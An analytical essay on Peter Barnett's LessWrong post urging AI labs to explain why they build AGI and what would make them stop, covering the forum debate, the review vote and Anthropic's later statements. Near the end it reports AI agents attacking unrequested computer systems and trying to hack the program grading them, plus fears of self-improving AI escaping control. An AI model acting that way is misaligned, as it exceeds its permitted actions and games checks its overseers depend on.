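# Peter Barnett's "Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI", its review, and the labs' later statements

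## What the post asked the labs to say

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* on 17 October 2023 on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. He asked the companies building the most capable AI to say openly why they are building something that, by their own account, could cause human extinction, and what would make them stop. The post takes about a minute to read and came 37th in the forum's vote on the best posts of 2023, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*.

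AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The companies trying to build it do not agree on a definition. Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, reports that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", that Google DeepMind has published a scale of levels, and that some experts at Anthropic quibble with the term. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. Barnett calls the companies "the labs", as most people in the field do. Much of their progress comes from scaling, which means training AI with more computing power and data to make it more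 capable.

Barnett had been at MIRI for ten months when he wrote the post. According to MIRI's staff page *Peter Barnett*, he has a master's degree in physics, came to AI safety through the first cohort of the MATS training programme, and worked on reward learning at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on technical alignment and later moved to its Technical Governance Team. MIRI describes him as a founding researcher of that team, working on what AI evaluations can and cannot do for regulation, and still listed him in July 2026. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives MIRI's position that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

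### The argument

Barnett's case against the labs rests almost entirely on their own statements. Barnett writes that three of the big labs say that they care about alignment and that misaligned AI may threaten humanity's existence. Their leaders also say clearly that they do not know how to build safe, aligned AGI. Their best plan is to give the problem to a different AI and hope that it finds the answer. Meanwhile they keep building, which Barnett calls "a very bad idea".

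Barnett does not name the three labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit the description best, because leaders of all three had said publicly that AI might end the world.

A footnote explains that passing the problem to another AI refers to two approaches. One is an automated alignment researcher, which is an AI system built to do alignment research. The other is scalable oversight, a family of methods by which people, usually with help from AI, supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. Both approaches look circular, because a developer has to trust the helper before anyone has worked out how to make such systems trustworthy. The usual reply is that the helper can be weaker than the system it helps to align, and weak enough for people to check. Barnett does not discuss this reply, and he does not need to, because his complaint is that the labs are proceeding on a hope.

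Three years later, the hope is much the same. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence. Patel summarises the plan as having AIs work out the solution while AI is rapidly improving itself.

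Having called the labs' course a very bad idea, Barnett grants that some reasons would make it more reasonable. He offers four as examples:

- A lab may want to reach AGI first because it thinks the alternative is a less safety-focused lab getting there.
- It may fear "multi-polar scenarios", in which several actors each have their own AGI.
- It may worry about competition from other nations, and Barnett mentions China.
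- It may think that researchers need to work with large models in order to align larger ones, and that some other factor means the larger ones are coming soon anyway.

Each of the four reasons rests on a claim about what other people will do, not on benefits of AGI such as cures for diseases or economic growth. Each therefore implies that the lab would behave differently if those people did. On that basis, Barnett asks any lab with such reasons to tell the public and policymakers what they are, and to say that it will stop scaling or trying to build AGI when they no longer hold.

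Policymakers matter here because a government can at least try to stop a lab's rivals or negotiate with China, which the lab cannot do itself. If legislators know that a lab would rather not be racing, they have grounds to think it would accept a rule that binds everybody, and they can quote its own words if it lobbies against one.

### The model statement

Barnett then drafts the kind of statement he would like a lab to publish. It runs to a single paragraph and contains seven separate claims, which together make a test that anyone can apply to what a lab has said:

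1. The lab is trying to build AGI.
2. AGI is very dangerous and could cause human extinction.
3. A specific situation, which the lab describes, compels it to build AGI anyway.
4. The lab wishes that it did not have to.
5. Its building AGI makes human extinction less likely.
6. Outside that situation, it would stop.
7. Certain observations about the world, specific and verifiable, would make it strongly consider stopping.

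Another footnote extends the admission in part 1 to scaling AI systems "to levels that are not known to be safe", so it also covers a lab that dislikes the term AGI or defines it so strictly that nobody is building it yet. A footnote to part 3 requires the lab to specify the situation. The lab would have to write something like "because we expect this named rival to train a comparable system within a year, with weaker safeguards" rather than "given the competitive environment".

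Part 4 means that a company building AGI mainly because it expects wonderful results could not honestly sign Barnett's statement, since it would have no cause for regret. Such a company might still owe the public an explanation, but a different one.

Part 5 makes the strongest claim, that the world is safer with the lab in the race than out of it. A lab can believe this without thinking that its own work is safe. To use invented numbers, suppose a lab believes that its one serious rival, left alone, would build AGI with a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that its own AGI would carry a 10% chance. If competing gives the lab an even chance of arriving first, the overall risk is the average of the two, 15%. Part 5 then holds, even though the lab is taking part in a race with a 15% chance of killing everyone.

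Suppose that competition makes both developers hurry, which adds six percentage points to each figure. The overall risk is then 21%, compared with 20% if the lab had stayed out, so part 5 is false. A lab that asserts part 5 therefore needs a view on how much its own presence speeds up the others. The model statement does not require the lab to publish that view, which seems a real gap.

The same numbers show why an honest lab loses nothing extra by accepting part 6. If the rival stops, the lab can keep building and run a 10% risk, or stop too and run almost none for as long as the halt lasts. A lab that builds only to keep a worse developer from winning should therefore stop as well.

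### Trying to fill in the brackets

In part 7 of his draft, Barnett puts square brackets where the observations should go and gives no examples. A lab needs to fill them with a stopping condition, which is an observation about the world that the lab states in advance, that outsiders can check, and that would lead the lab to consider stopping. How hard this is depends on the reason the lab gives for building AGI.

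A lab that is building AGI to beat a less careful lab can state the clearest condition. It names the rival, and the condition is met when the rival announces that it has stopped training larger models and admits inspectors to its data centres, and the inspectors confirm for six months that no training run has passed a stated size. This check is at least feasible, because frontier training takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide. The lab must name the rival, or give a rule that picks out the rivals, because otherwise there will always be some other careless developer to point to.

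A second condition, which a lab might like less, is that it can no longer be first. A lab racing to be first would then have lost its reason to race, so it could say that it would reconsider if its best model trailed the leader's by a set margin on agreed tests for a year. A third possible condition, that the rival becomes just as careful, works badly because the lab itself judges whether its competitor is "less safety-focused", and outsiders have no agreed scale for checking that judgment.

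Fear of several competing AGIs is a more awkward reason to build one. One could count the developers able to train at the frontier, and a merger of projects or a treaty creating a single international project would visibly reduce the number to one. But a lab that enters the field because it fears having many developers adds to their number. Its reason supports building only while it has a realistic chance of becoming the sole developer or joining whoever does. If several companies reach similar capability within months of each other, which can also be observed, the outcome it feared has happened and building more no longer prevents it. Some writers also dispute the underlying belief that many AGIs are worse than one. They argue that if each system has only a small chance of being aligned, people are better off with many systems, a few of which will be on their side, than with only one. No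 observation made beforehand can settle that dispute, so this reason gives a checkable condition about the number of developers but not about the danger.

Competition from other nations resembles competition from another lab, except that the competitors are governments. A treaty that capped the size of training runs, with inspections on both sides, would be a public and checkable event. Negotiating and enforcing one would be far harder than writing the condition down, because chips are small and methods spread. Outsiders could not check a softer condition that a lab might prefer, such as evidence that China is not racing, because much of the best evidence would be secret intelligence.

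The reason that gives outsiders the least to check is that labs need to study large models in order to align larger ones, which Barnett pairs with the claim that larger models are coming anyway. That second claim would no longer hold under the same verified halt or treaty as before. The first is a judgement about research. A lab could publish a list of alignment experiments that require a bigger model and promise to reconsider once it had run them. Outsiders could then check that the experiments took place, but they could hardly check whether the experiments had needed a bigger model, and researchers can always think of more experiments.

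A lab relying on this reason would also have to say in advance what it will conclude if its alignment methods fail on its current model. The failure would be evidence that going further is dangerous but also, by the lab's own logic, that more study of large models is necessary. A speaker in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a LessWrong dialogue from later in October 2023 that links to Barnett's post, described the same difficulty with research meant to detect misaligned systems. The speaker expected plenty of evidence of misalignment within a few years, and found that people surprisingly often had no answer when asked what they would then do.

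Most labs would probably give more than one reason for building AGI, and each reason adds a condition that must be met before the lab would stop. A lab that cites both a careless rival and China still has a reason to build after the rival halts. A verified halt by every developer in the world able to train at the frontier is the only event that would remove nearly all the reasons at once. A lab could write that into the brackets and satisfy part 7 while privately thinking it will never happen, because Barnett's wording requires observations to be specific and verifiable, but not likely. A reader would therefore also want to know how likely the lab thinks the event is.

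### Why the lab promises only to consider stopping

Under part 6, the lab would stop, while under part 7 it would only "strongly consider" stopping. Barnett does not explain the weaker wording, but the examples above suggest a reason. Part 6 concerns the situation itself, while part 7 concerns signs that the situation has changed, and those signs can be misleading. A rival may pass six months of inspections and then train in secret in the seventh. Another reason for building may also have grown stronger in the meantime. A lab that promised to stop automatically on a given sign would have to stop even if it could see that the sign was false.

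One speaker in the dialogue offers another explanation. The speaker distinguishes a summary of what an organisation expects to decide in various circumstances from a text that binds it to decide that way. The speaker suspects that organisations asked for a binding text will commit to nothing real, and that the result will not even reflect what their leaders believe. Barnett mostly wants to know what the leaders believe. The speaker also proposes "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which companies would state when they would stop scaling and when they would resume, so that others could criticise the terms. Barnett's part 7 is close to this, though it has no conditions for resuming. The other speaker likes the idea but objects that the right moment to pause also depends on what safeguards a company has in place.

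A different kind of document, the responsible scaling policy (RSP), covers safeguards. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had appeared three weeks before Barnett's post. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines an RSP by the level of capability that a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and by the conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous until those protections improve. The trigger in an RSP is therefore a fact about the lab's own model, whereas Barnett's is a fact about the outside world, and either can occur without the other. If every rival halted tomorrow, a lab with good safeguards could keep scaling under its RSP, while part 7 would have it reconsider the whole project. If its own model became too dangerous for its safeguards, the RSP would call for a pause even if nothing about the rivals had changed.

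The softer verb makes part 7 hard to enforce, because nobody outside a lab can see whether it is considering something. A lab could meet its own stopping condition, discuss it and carry on. No part of the statement calls for a lab to pause while its rivals continue, so a lab could sign all seven parts and never slow down. A promise to publish the decision and the reasons for it, whichever way it went, would make part 7 much easier to enforce, but Barnett's draft does not include one. He says that labs that publish no such statement at all should not be surprised if others think they are building AGI recklessly, which is milder than his opening.

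## How readers and the 2023 Annual Review judged it

Most commenters on Barnett's post liked his request. They argued about how a candid statement would hurt a lab and whether lab leaders feel the regret he wanted them to express. More than a year later, LessWrong's users returned to the post in the Annual Review, in which they nominate, review and vote on posts at least a year old.

### A cheaper request, and the price of candour

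One commenter proposed that labs start with something smaller, a page on their websites giving their views on the risk from powerful AI. In the commenter's example, which used made-up numbers, a lab's leaders put the chance that AI kills more than a billion people at around 10%, and the chance that an AI from their own lab does so within five years at around 3%. They also give separate figures for an AI taking over much of the world mostly by itself and for terrorists using AI. Labs often write "catastrophe" or "AI safety" without making clear what they mean, and the commenter wanted them to link those words to the page every time. Even an optimistic page would be enough, because it would give critics a definite claim to dispute.

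The commenter thought Barnett's version was more demanding for labs and better. The commenter's page would cover only part 2 of the model statement, the admission of danger, and a lab could publish it without giving a reason for building AGI or a condition for stopping. But the page would include the lab's estimate of the risk from its own systems, whereas Barnett's draft contains no numbers. Without numbers, it is hard to assess part 5, the claim that the lab's work makes extinction less likely. Readers would also need the lab's estimate of the risk if it dropped out, which neither version includes.

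The commenter thought customers might see a lab with such a page as crazy, and suggested that labs publish together if antitrust law allows it. A second commenter expected serious damage. If OpenAI announced a 10% chance that its AGI would kill a billion people while Meta kept calling such talk fearmongering, this commenter argued, businesses would rather buy from Meta, and in the worst case regulators would go after OpenAI and treat Meta far more gently.

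One commenter replied that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already said publicly that there was around a 25% chance his technology could end human civilisation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was roughly dismissive of that risk. As far as the commenter knew, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had lost much business over Amodei's statement. The commenter also asked whether regulators had ever singled out a company for saying that its whole industry needed regulation, and nobody in the thread gave an example.

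This is decent evidence, though outsiders cannot count the customers who quietly left. An interview remark also commits a company to less than an official statement, which lawyers and regulators can cite against it. Still, if a chief executive can say 25% in an interview without visible harm, the lab cannot easily argue that publishing the figure on a web page would ruin it.

In another comment, a reader feared that public statements might help shape laws that would let labs build the first, weaker AGIs but stop them from using those systems to develop protections against superintelligence.

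### Do the labs wish they didn't have to?

One reader pointed out that OpenAI had already explained why it was building AGI, in its essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and asked whether Barnett would be happy if other labs wrote something similar. The reader conceded that the essay did not discuss what would make OpenAI stop, but also doubted that labs wish they didn't have to build AGI. That doubt may be the best objection in the thread, because a lab that is mostly enthusiastic about building AGI could not honestly sign part 4.

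Another commenter offered contrary evidence. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, had said in a talk that he had spoken to the heads of "all of these labs" and that they all said approximately what was in Barnett's draft. The commenter thought the public should not have to learn this through Leahy. Someone asked which labs Leahy meant and got no answer. A second-hand report of private conversations is weak evidence, but the lab leaders could settle the question themselves in a sentence or two, which supports Barnett's request.

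Another commenter wanted labs to disclose selfish motives along with altruistic ones. For example, a chief executive might want AGI soon because it could bring life-extending technology in time to benefit them, or might want the power that comes with it. The commenter also asked for real estimates of the risk, with the data and methods behind them.

This commenter said that advancing humanity's technology was at least arguably a reason to build AGI. Someone replied that this was not a reason to build AGI now, because the benefits would still be there in 20 years, when researchers had had more time to work on safety. The two then agreed that only discounting the future very steeply could justify hurrying, and that discounting it because one expects to die first is selfish.

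They judged this too quickly. Roughly 60 million people die every year, so a 20-year delay means about 1.2 billion deaths, and someone who hopes AGI will cure most diseases can want to prevent them for unselfish reasons. Waiting may still be right. Those deaths equal about 15% of the people now alive. Even if AGI would prevent all of them and future generations count for nothing, waiting saves more lives in expectation when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 15 percentage points. A lab that builds AGI for its benefits could publish its own estimate of how much a delay would improve safety.

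A comment on Barnett's mention of China raises a problem for part 5. The commenter thought the Chinese government was less likely than some other possible developers to kill everyone by accident, but more likely to succeed in using a superintelligence to make its own rule permanent. A lab that fears permanent rule by the Chinese government has a serious reason to race, but winning would not obviously make extinction less likely, so the lab could not honestly sign part 5.

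The same writer expected more developers to acquire the means to build AGI as computing gets cheaper. A long pause would then require keeping chips, talent and know-how from everyone. If so, it gets harder each year to meet a stopping condition that requires every rival to halt.

### A harsher case for openness

In the same month, Leahy and Gabe, who signs with one name, made a much angrier case for openness in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people in AI safety who thought it would be great if AGI development stopped, but considered a halt infeasible and so argued in public only for milder measures. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because hiding a belief predictably leads other people to believe something false. They also think it is self-defeating, because when most people who favour a halt keep quiet, the few who speak up look like extremists, which makes it harder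 for others to join them. They wrote that many lab leaders will say in private that progress should stop, but not in public, because it would hurt them in the race.

They accused Paul Christiano of the "loudest silence". Someone, evidently Christiano, replied in the thread that he has never hidden his views and linked to his *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. There he writes that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause would reduce risk significantly if the world were united behind that aim. Since it is not, he supports both RSPs and regulation. He thinks a pause in the West alone would have more ambiguous effects, because development could move to laxer countries and labs could later catch up quickly using more hardware.

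Christiano's post does much of what Barnett asked of labs, though Christiano speaks only for himself. He says what he would want in a better-coordinated world and why he works for something weaker in this one, so he doesn't mislead his readers. His example is limited evidence of whether a lab could be as frank without harming itself, because his organization, the Alignment Research Center, is a nonprofit with no customers who might be alarmed.

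Several readers objected to the word "lying". One said that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 as long as they don't hide their preference. Another agreed that people should state the risk plainly but did not think they should have to endorse a pause. This reader argued that climate researchers had helped by saying the danger was real, but that pressuring them to support shrinking the economy had done harm. Barnett's draft asks labs for both kinds of statement, in parts 2 and 6.

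In *On Lies and Liars*, one of the two authors accepted that the first essay had lacked nuance but kept the broad definition of lying. The author also warned readers not to rely on encouraging statements that lab employees make in private but will not commit to in public. By that standard, readers should not give much weight to what lab heads told Leahy either.

It is harder to tell whether candour wins or loses influence with politicians. A commenter who had spoken to people working in AI policy knew second-hand of someone in Washington who had lost standing by voicing serious concern about AI takeover. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes its author's advice to the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. Legislators weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that even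 the mild version had been slightly too controversial. The author drew a different conclusion, noting that politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz were still treating AI mainly as a race with China. Nobody tried the blunter bill, so the episode cannot show which of them was right.

### The vote

According to *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, users have two weeks to nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post with two positive votes advances. Anyone may write reviews during the next four weeks, and a post needs at least one to reach the final vote, which lasts two weeks. Only people who opened their accounts before 2023 may vote.

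Voters rate how important a post is. A vote of strength 1 means that it was good, 4 that it was quite important, and 9 that it was a crucial piece of intellectual progress. A vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 points, so strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses ten and strength 9 uses 45. Each voter has 500 points, enough for fifty votes of strength 4 but only eleven of strength 9. The site then multiplies each vote by the user's voting power, which rises with other members' approval of their writing. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, most long-standing members have a multiplier of about eight or nine, and a few reach 14.

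Users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them. Of these, 209 qualified by receiving at least one review and a positive vote total, and the site honoured the top 50. Barnett's post placed 37th, in the top 1% of the year's posts. The results list shows it as number 36 because the numbering starts at 0.

The 408 voters were volunteers from a forum where many people already worry about AI, and only 161 of them cast the six votes the organisers had asked for. Their verdict is good evidence that experienced LessWrong readers still valued the post after its novelty had worn off, but it is little evidence of whether lab leaders found the argument persuasive or whether a lab that complied would lose customers. A voter could also think the request important while expecting every lab to ignore it.

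Two posts made more drastic demands than Barnett's. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls for a worldwide halt and came sixth. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* came 138th. One commenter on that post thought the risk of new labs replacing the closed ones was less worrying than it seems, because the existing labs' founders had believed in AGI when the subject was still taboo and offered no obvious profit.

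The ranking fits readers who prefer a universal halt, or honesty about why there isn't one, to closing some labs while others might continue. But Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and is its best-known writer, so his high ranking may be due as much to his reputation as to the policy.

Posts both for and against RSPs ranked lower than Barnett's. *RSPs are pauses done right* came 158th, and *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* came 210th. Leahy and Gabe's essay does not appear in the ranking.

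### The review

The review of Barnett's post is four sentences long. The reviewer calls it perfunctory and says they wrote it to get the post into the final phase. Under the rules, a post needed at least one review to get there, however many people had nominated it.

The reviewer calls the post solid and "still good", general praise of a kind that the organisers had told reviewers was not very useful. More substantively, the reviewer thinks that a responsible developer should not pause while its rivals carry on. But it should talk about the "crazy situation" it is in, the costs and benefits of its options, what it would do in different scenarios, and how large it thinks the risks are.

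This is compatible with the model statement, which does not call for a unilateral pause. The reviewer's version leaves out the regret in part 4, so an enthusiastic lab could honestly comply with it. Unlike Barnett's draft, it also requires an account of the alternatives that the lab considered and rejected. For example, a lab could explain why it builds frontier models instead of studying other companies' models.

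The reviewer says that no lab had done this by then, and that *Core Views*, Anthropic's 2023 essay on AI safety, does not qualify. The reviewer doesn't argue for either claim, so readers have to check both against what the labs have published. One short review also cannot represent the forum's opinion, although voters had to at least skim the reviews before finalising their votes.

The Future of Life Institute has since examined the labs' candour more systematically. Its *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) collects public statements by AI companies and their leaders about extreme risks. For Anthropic, it lists Amodei's warning to Congress that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years, and four company leaders' signatures on a 2023 statement about extinction risk. Such statements cover some of part 2 of Barnett's draft, but a lab can make them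 without saying why it is building AGI or what would make it stop.

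## What Anthropic has said since

The LessWrong reviewer wrote that no lab had done what Barnett asked, and named one document that fell short, Anthropic's March 2023 essay on AI safety. Anthropic published the essay seven months before Barnett's post, so it cannot be a reply to him, but in it the company explains why it trains frontier models despite its worries about AI.

### The case for working with large models

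Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) relies mainly on a reason that Barnett later listed, that researchers need large models to learn how to align larger ones. Anthropic gives four arguments for it. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. Researchers need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need convincing evidence, which Anthropic expects to get only by using large models. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it can't rent another lab's models instead, because its researchers need to look inside a model and retrain it, which takes more access than customers get.

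Anthropic admits that research meant to make AI safer could also speed up the release of dangerous systems. As an example of restraint, it says it trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the best public systems had narrowed the gap with it.

These arguments justify working near the frontier. Anthropic was worried that careful researchers would study only systems "far behind the frontier". The arguments don't show that a safety-minded company has to lead, and Anthropic didn't claim that they did.

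Anthropic also describes what it would do depending on how hard alignment turns out to be, which is one of the things the reviewer wanted. If alignment is easy, the company would speed up the benefits of AI and perhaps turn to its effects on society. If alignment is hard but possible, it would look for safe training methods and spread them. If alignment is impossible, Anthropic says nobody should build very advanced AI, and it would gather the evidence and "sound the alarm". In a slightly less bad case, it might support halting AI progress while research continued. Because signs of these last two cases could be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic wrote that it should act as if it might be in one of them until it had enough evidence that it was not.

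But these worlds differ only in how hard alignment is, whereas Barnett was asking about worlds that differ in what rivals and governments do. Anthropic doesn't say what it would do if OpenAI closed or China signed a treaty, or which experimental result would persuade it that alignment is impossible. It writes about catastrophe but never extinction, and doesn't claim that the world is safer with Anthropic in it. It comes closest to regret when it says that it might prefer the transition to take centuries, but has to prepare for the outcomes it expects. The reviewer's verdict was therefore right by Barnett's standard, though it seems a little harsh by the reviewer's own, looser standard.

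In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak complained that it didn't discuss incentives. The founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to go faster, so a claim that they will resist needs a long defence. He also said the essay didn't address how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. This second gap is more serious for Barnett's purposes, because whether Anthropic makes extinction less likely depends on how much it speeds up its rivals.

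### A promise to pause, and its exceptions

Anthropic also wrote in the 2023 essay that it planned to commit publicly to training models past certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It did so that September in its first responsible scaling policy, which committed the company to pause scaling whenever its models became too capable for its existing safeguards.

This went further than Barnett's draft in one respect, since it meant pausing even if rivals continued. But such a pause ends when the safeguards are ready, so a lab could fully comply with its scaling policy for ten years without saying what would remove its reason for building AGI.

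Anthropic's policy first took rivals into account through exceptions to its rules. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, though it said that if it used the exception, it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral promise and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still committed to delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

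Like Barnett's stopping condition, the revised promise depends partly on a fact about the outside world, in this case whether Anthropic is leading. But Anthropic judges this itself, and the answer determines only whether the company is in a position to wait. Anthropic was more candid about its reasoning in the revision but made a much weaker promise.

### A bet that AI is coming anyway

In December 2025 kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted a text in which Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The commenter was scornful, citing Anthropic's dealings with the US Department of Defense and the contractor Palantir. They thought the real danger was that the rich and powerful would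 monopolise the technology.

Anthropic repeated the bet in January 2026 in its constitution for Claude, the document it uses in training to shape the model's values and character. It added that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure.

No other Anthropic document comes as close to parts 3 and 4 of the model statement, where a lab describes the situation that compels it to build and says it wishes it didn't have to. "Coming regardless" is a claim about the world that evidence could disprove, but Anthropic doesn't say what evidence would. Acting on the claim also helps make it true, since a company that spends billions on frontier models gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Anthropic regrets the way the world is developing AI, but a company can regret that and still be glad to take part.

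### Amodei changes his mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI development was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he was calling for a slowdown.

The company had moved part of the way in June, reporting in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. It thought the trend could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and that people might then be more likely to lose control. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the world would benefit from being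 able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. The blogger found this hard to take seriously from a company whose revenue would continue during a pause. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and said that Elon Musk, for one, would never slow down. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a slowdown or pause would work.

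Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says two things convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

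He proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all wrote on social media that they agreed that a slower pace was needed. These posts aren't binding, so Giansiracusa may still be right about what Musk would do.

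Amodei's change of mind is relevant to Barnett's request because it rests on two fairly specific observations, both of which outsiders can partly check. Part 7 asks for such observations in advance. If Amodei could name them in September, he could presumably have said in January what sort of incident would change his mind, and he could say now what sort would make him stop.

The essay also weakens Anthropic's original reason for building. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, researchers have plenty to study without a larger model, and the argument from *Core Views* no longer gives Anthropic much reason to train one soon. Anthropic could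 reply that methods which work on today's models may fail on larger ones, but that is true at every size, so it gives no basis for deciding when to stop.

### Sixty to ninety days, or fourteen

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

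Anthropic's own wait is shorter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days and may lengthen the period over time. Anthropic also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, and will delay it further if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay, which had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

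Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14 days left him nearly speechless. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure for the proposal, and that the driver has to stop.

Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that there will be six more generations of Claude between the take-off of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six of Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Six of the proposed law's 60- to 90-day waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models during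 a wait.

The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 gives a rough idea of how much competition affects Anthropic's behaviour. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the need to balance safety against investors' pressure to release models. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, though Fortune reported that public shareholders have almost no control under the company's October filing. Investors cannot vote Amodei out for waiting longer, but they can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the wealth of employees who hold shares. Matuschak had found these incentives missing from the 2023 essay.

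*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. This criticism has some merit. Amodei himself wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, and a rule that slows everyone equally tends to protect whoever is ahead.

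But other parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should remain free in most areas to pass stricter safety laws than the federal one, and that obeying the law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits. For Barnett's purposes, the proposals also have an advantage over a private conversation with a lab leader, because policymakers can now quote Anthropic's chief executive asking them to slow his company down.

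### Why Anthropic has to be at the frontier

Some critics think Anthropic broke an understanding that it would stay behind the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic says the company's leaders more than once led employees, early investors and others to believe this, and that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

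The 2023 essay gives this complaint some support. Anthropic held Claude back until others had nearly caught up, as a company would if it meant to stay second. But it did not promise in the essay to keep doing so, and it said openly that it would work with frontier systems. It is harder to establish what investors and staff heard in private.

Amodei's current answer is what he calls the Race to the Top, in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it for fear of losing staff or customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually become much more interested in it. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also admits that the method works better for the leading company, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

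In a footnote, Amodei concedes that a company can improve other companies' practices without leading, though its influence is weaker. Whether Anthropic should lead depends on whether the extra influence outweighs the harm of speeding up AI development. He says that the company's record supports the strategy and that it has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, but he does not estimate either effect. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's own practices badly inadequate.

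Mowshowitz also objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if developers do their jobs properly. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In 2023 Anthropic said it should assume that alignment might be impossible until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It should now tell readers what that evidence is, especially since, by Amodei's own account, agents at several companies misbehaved over the summer.

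### Part by part

Across these documents, Anthropic does much better on the seven-part test than it did in 2023, but it still fails the two parts about stopping.

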